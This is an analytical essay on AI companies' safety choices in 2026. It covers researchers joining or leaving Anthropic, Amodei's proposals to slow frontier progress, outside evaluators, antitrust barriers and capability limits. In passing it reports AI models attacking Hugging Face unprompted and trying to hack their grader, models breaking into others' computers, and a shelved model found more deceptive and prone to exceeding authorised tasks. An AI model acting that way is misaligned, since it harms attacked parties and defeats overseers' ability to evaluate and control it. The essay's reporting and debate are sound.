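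The argument is demanding. Suppose an early failure would kill a thousand people and a later one a million. Even if the early failure is certain without safety work, postponing it is worthwhile only if the chance of the later failure is below 1 in 1,000.

Amodei would reject the assumption that failure is inevitable, since he thinks good choices can make the risks very small. The argument also assumes that an early failure would prevent a later, larger one, perhaps by frightening people into stopping. There is little sign of that so far: OpenAI resumed testing within days of the server crash its models caused in July 2026. If developers resume work after every accident, a small accident doesn't prevent a large one, and precautions that prevent accidents are worth having.

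Cappelen and colleagues' objection is more persuasive for particular kinds of safety work. Anthropic acknowledges that methods for making models helpful and honest are often economically valuable, so they help pay for more powerful models. It also says that the most pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. In that case, methods that make today's models behave well would encourage people to build systems those methods can't control. Research that tests whether a method works, or finds hidden faults in a model, is less open to the objection because it can give people a reason to stop.

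### Joining despite grave doubts

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, accepted much of the case against Anthropic before he went to work there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained his decision to move after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and similar companies are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He doesn't think that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, or that its benefits currently justify the risk. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

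Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character because he thought this might be the most useful thing he could do to make AI safer. He also supports the right kind of global prohibition on developing superintelligence until people know far better how to do it safely. These positions are consistent, because someone can want everybody to stop and, while they don't, try to improve what they are building. Bethe reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb, but Carlsmith, unlike Bethe, says his own side may need to stop first. He thinks there may come a point when Anthropic should leave the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away.

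The argument also fits Carlsmith's work better than it would have fit George's, because Carlsmith can do good by being better at his job. George could do good in the weapons laboratory only by being less productive than his replacement. But a well-behaved Claude may attract more customers, and so help fund the more powerful models Carlsmith fears.

Lowering the risk doesn't fully answer Carlsmith's own objection that no company has the right to endanger everyone. A company that cuts the danger from 20% to 16% still imposes the 16% without permission. Carlsmith seems to regard this as a reason to change the rules rather than to stay away, while Williams might have called it a reason to stay away whatever the effect on the total risk.

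Readers of Carlsmith's post pressed him hardest about money. One commenter, Adam, asked why someone who would help judge whether a model was safe should accept shares that might lose their value if he decided it was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and said that turning down the shares would remove much of it. He still planned to accept them for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion said that shares hardly affected his decisions, and someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

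In his notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak extends this complaint to the whole company. He found that the 2023 essay didn't discuss how incentives would affect the founders, investors and staff, all of whom would gain enormously from moving faster. Anthropic did concede in the essay that its work on AI might bias its expectations about the technology, but a general admission of bias doesn't correct it. Carlsmith's answer is more specific. He named his conflict, said what might make him give up the shares, and promised to keep reviewing the decision, though he would still be the one reviewing it, with more money at stake each time the company grew.

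## September to December 2026: a resignation and calls to slow down

Carlsmith joined Anthropic although he thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the company on 8 September 2026 with much the same worry. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

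Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger, who kept his job, added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

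### Why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

The two men agree that AI might kill everyone and that Anthropic hasn't worked out how to prevent it, so something else must explain why only one of them left.

Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). This was the calculated bet, and he no longer accepted it. To accept it, he would have had to believe that Anthropic's rivals were much more dangerous and that Anthropic would stay careful under pressure. In an interview (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), he said that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and could help justify pushing ahead. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise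 safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected pressure to do so, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

He also had an objection that did not depend on the size of the risk. In a post quoted by the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), he wrote that the last stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office messaging service). Carlsmith had much the same objection but took the job anyway.

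Hubinger didn't explain in his reply why he was staying. Stanciuc infers that Hubinger thinks stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, said, speaking only for himself, that the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they tend to be.

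Hubinger may not need that argument, because he works on alignment, whereas Coxon worked on pretraining. Pretraining research makes models more capable, so someone who fears capable models can justify doing it only by believing that his employer's lead makes the world safer. Coxon therefore had to accept the calculated bet to stay. An alignment researcher who finds a method that works lowers the danger even if his employer should never have existed, so Hubinger could reject the bet and still have a good reason to carry on. He would have to take into account that his work also attracts customers and reassures officials, which helps pay for the models he fears.

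Coxon's departure probably did little to slow Anthropic's research, since he had been there only four months and the company can hire other pretraining researchers. He had more influence through what he said, urging researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions rather than keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway." He had a much better chance of starting one of Glover's spirals than Rotblat did, because Rotblat had to hide his reasons for leaving.

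paddo counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post within five days, against about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and 1 million for an Anthropic researcher's in February 2026. All three gave similar warnings. paddo attributes the difference to replies from Hubinger, Marks and other current employees, who confirmed what Coxon had said. That is plausible, though the timing also helped, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers that summer. The episode suggests that a resignation and a frank colleague who stays can achieve more together than either would alone.

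Some critics say the resignation was less spontaneous than it looked. *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) reports that Coxon acknowledged he had spoken to The Wall Street Journal beforehand and had asked a group chat of about ten people, including the founder of an AI safety nonprofit, to spread his post. Geudens also complains that Coxon never explained how very powerful systems would kill everyone. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom who chose his moment with the help of an organised network.

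An announcement can be both planned and sincere, and Goertzel himself thinks the fear is heartfelt. But if Coxon already feared AI before he took these jobs, his three years of making models more capable are harder to explain. He may have accepted the calculated bet at first and lost confidence in it later, or he may have been acting against his own judgement until he left. His resignation is good evidence of what he believed in September 2026, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he criticised it just as sharply.

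Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, had left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. "I console myself with the normal excuse," he told the New York Times: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." By calling it an excuse, he seemed to admit that it didn't quite satisfy him. Somebody else probably would have done it eventually, but few people worked on neural networks for much of his career, so it might have happened years later. When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander.

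### Amodei's case for slowing down

Others in the industry had asked for a change of pace before Coxon did. On 28 July more than 1,290 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. Notebookcheck lists Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among them. The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools (Fortune, 2026).

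Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's models worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire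 internet through a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei opposed slowing down in 2023, when Musk and others called for a six-month pause, and he still thinks he was right. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or launch cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from the extra months. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

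This is a reasonable answer about alignment research, but governments and companies could have used the time too. They could have spent 2023 working out how to measure AI progress, check one another's claims and agree on limits, without needing dangerous models. Three years later, Amodei signed a letter complaining that the tools for doing this didn't exist.

Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only one of them on its own. It would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Amodei wants governments to require other leading developers to do the same.

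The next step depends on Anthropic's rivals, because companies in democratic countries would have to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help where the law makes agreement difficult. In the last step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments and find ways to check that everyone kept to it. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in that order.

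So Anthropic can do what it offered to do alone without slowing down. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had suggested that the solution might include a temporary ban on improving models. paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control. That is partly right, but a temporary ban would also need governments to enforce it. The two men disagree most directly about whether a company should keep building while it waits for governments to act.

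The evaluators could still be important, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can check that others are doing so. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing tech executives' manifestos, doubts that they would be an effective check. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that banks admit government supervisors because the law requires it, while Anthropic would be admitting evaluators voluntarily. He has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and predicts that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Evaluators will be no more independent if the company's investors pay them as much as its staff. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

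Karpf's warning about pay is convincing, but METR did better than he expected that autumn. Anthropic admitted crossing its own warning threshold days after METR published its findings. Outside evaluators can embarrass a company but can't make it change course, and Anthropic's redactions show that they can't always tell the public what they have seen.

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He described Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards following these rules, and said he hoped to formalise them. By then the embedded evaluators had started work.

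Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supports much of the proposal, thinks the reasoning behind it is too optimistic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most of the problems with today's models. But he thinks Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate for superintelligence, so its rivals would not be safe even if they copied all of them. He also thinks Anthropic makes its rivals hurry by racing to stay in front. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence supports his view of the precautions.

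### Wanting a joint slowdown while carrying on alone

A person can consistently wish that everybody would stop doing something while doing it himself, so the obvious reply to these companies, "If you want to slow down, slow down," doesn't show that they are inconsistent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why AI companies might be in that position. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

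A company can want a joint slowdown without being in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, each with one rival, rate the possible outcomes from 0 to 10, counting both safety and profit. Their ratings differ only for the outcome where they race ahead while the rival holds back.

| | Rival slows down | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Either company slows down | 8 | 2 |
| A cautious company carries on | 6 | 4 |
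| An ambitious company carries on | 10 | 4 |

Both companies prefer a joint slowdown, which they rate at 8, to a race, which they rate at 4. But each will keep developing if it expects the other to. So either could sincerely sign the July letter and still start training a new model.

They would behave differently if the rival seemed ready to slow down. The cautious company mainly needs reassurance, and would slow down as soon as it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. The ambitious company would carry on even if it were certain that its rival was slowing down, because it prefers 10 points to 8. It would keep an agreement only if a law imposed a penalty worth more than two points for breaking it.

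To show that it is the cautious kind, a company could pay for ways to check compliance and be the first to let others inspect it. It could also make a specific offer, such as promising to delay its next large training run by six months if two named rivals do the same. The company would give up almost nothing if the rivals refused, as with the conditional promise open to the six imaginary chemists, but it would have to delay if they agreed. A general wish for a slowdown commits the company to nothing, so that wish is much weaker evidence. Letting in Amodei's evaluators fits the cautious kind of company better than the ambitious kind, although a company could also do so to improve its reputation.

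American antitrust law makes specific offers to slow down risky, because it restricts agreements between competitors to produce less. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

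The antitrust risk is real, but it doesn't excuse much. It is a good reason for Amodei not to agree privately with Altman on a training schedule, but it doesn't justify either of them opposing strict legislation. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A company can also slow down by itself or ask Congress for limits that bind everyone, and competitors may generally lobby for such a law together.

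### Limits, and how to measure them

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web reported their proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

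The proposal resembles the 2018 promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful project that was close to success, but it would also require OpenAI to hold back when it was ahead. The proposal's weakness is that every developer has to agree on when a model has reached a limit.

Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely possibilities. Lower is better. Developers might agree, for example, not to train any model to a perplexity below 5, measured on an agreed set of texts, until it had passed certain safety tests. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that developers can calculate easily and outsiders can check.

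Jared Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text. The 1963 test ban had the same kind of gap, because it still allowed underground tests.

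Kaplan's objections are strong, but his reply is more encouraging than another general statement of support. A company that publishes figures gives its rivals something to check and criticise. In 1958, Western and Soviet scientists agreed on how to detect nuclear tests before their governments stopped testing. But every measure has faults, so a technical dispute can also become an easy way to postpone a decision. A company that wants limits but rejects perplexity as the measure should propose something better, perhaps a set of tests that includes hacking and AI research, and say what score would make it wait.

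### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people assume that talk of AI's dangers helps the companies building it. Some sceptics take the warnings for advertising, because an AI that could kill everyone would also be capable of useful work, such as a company's accounts. Others suspect that the companies want regulations that only the largest firms could afford to follow. In *don't trust the AI bros* (2026), Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say" but that the technology they are building is dangerous. She wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and to the communities that AI harms most, and to hold companies responsible for harm they have already done, without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest firms.

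Greer's position is coherent, and it is better than dismissing the danger because of who describes it. A tobacco company that admitted cigarettes were deadly would be right even if it had something to gain from the admission.

Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, says AI companies hypocritically warned of cyberattacks after blocking the regulations that might have prevented them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). If a company did both, that is strong evidence against it, because lobbying shows what a company is willing to spend money on. But companies have lobbied for different things, so the charge fits some better than others. In 2025, for example, Amodei publicly opposed an attempt to stop American states from regulating AI when there was no federal law to replace their rules.

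Karpf makes the most careful version of the complaint against Anthropic. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, because they would make other companies adopt practices it already follows.

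A rule that benefits Anthropic can still make the public safer, so the benefit doesn't show that the rule is bad. A better test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would make it lose its lead. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on an ability scale and a competitor's scores 90. If the law lets every company improve by at most 5 points a year, the leader can stay 10 points ahead while the law lasts. If the law instead bars every company from passing 105 without better safeguards, then at the same pace the leader has to wait after one year and the competitor can catch up after three.

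In September, Amodei wrote about limiting the rate of progress and said a coordinated slowdown needn't sacrifice "commercial advantage". Altman and Brockman proposed limits on ability, which would disadvantage a leading company more. This difference is some reason to suspect that self-interest shaped Amodei's plan. But he also has a good public reason for limiting the rate, since he fears that AI systems will improve too fast for researchers to keep up.

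Alexander rejects all these stories of a corporate plot. He cites warnings Amodei gave before Anthropic existed. He also points out that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. By contrast, LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

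The survey is good evidence that AI companies didn't make up the fear, but poor evidence of how large the danger is. Nolan cites an earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2022, in which the typical researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. Answers like these show that many researchers are worried, but they are personal estimates rather than measurements, as is Hubinger's 10%.

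Alexander's remaining argument is that anyone plotting to raise the share price this way would have to be incredibly dumb. He is right that few marketing departments would ask the head of alignment research to announce, shortly before a stock market listing, that the company had no plan for controlling its future products. But the announcement doesn't seem to have hurt the listing much. On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and their price rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press. The sale shows that a company can warn of human extinction and still attract investors, but it doesn't show that the warnings were advertising, since investors may have bought the shares despite them.

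If the warnings are sincere, critics can't accuse the executives who give them of dishonesty, but they can accuse them of knowingly risking people's lives, which is more serious. An executive who issued warnings while privately thinking AI was harmless would be lying to the public but not knowingly endangering it. One who believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone needs a much better reason to continue, because he knows what he may be helping to cause. Marks's description of senior staff as the most concerned therefore makes them look more honest but also leaves them with more to justify.

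### What the developers did next

OpenAI had already shown that it could pause training. Kahn (2026) reported that in August the company gave details of a two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack. On 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. About a week later, Pachocki called for a slower pace and said he favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules.

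The best evidence of OpenAI's restraint came at the end of September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Shelving a finished model in the middle of a race is expensive, and no law required OpenAI to do it. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

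Other releases hardly slowed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. The research group Epoch AI found that Fable 5.2 set a record on an index that combines many tests of ability, and that it beat the earlier trend. The companies had probably started work on these models before September, and three months is a short time to judge a change of policy. But Amodei had written that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and his company released Fable 5.2 two months later.

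Release dates are also an imperfect test of what he proposed. He fears AI systems that build better AI systems, and a developer could delay every product by six months while using such systems to speed up its internal research. Outsiders would learn more from knowing what share of its computing power a company gives to automated research and whether that share is rising. So far, only the company and any evaluators it gives access to can find that out.

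On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would have needed no licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

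A month later Amodei took a stronger position in public. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect AI companies from being sued for the harm they cause. He may have held this view all along and the bill was badly drafted, or the criticism may have changed his mind. The drafts Anthropic sends to Congress when it expects nobody else to read them are better evidence of what the company wants than its chief executive's essays.
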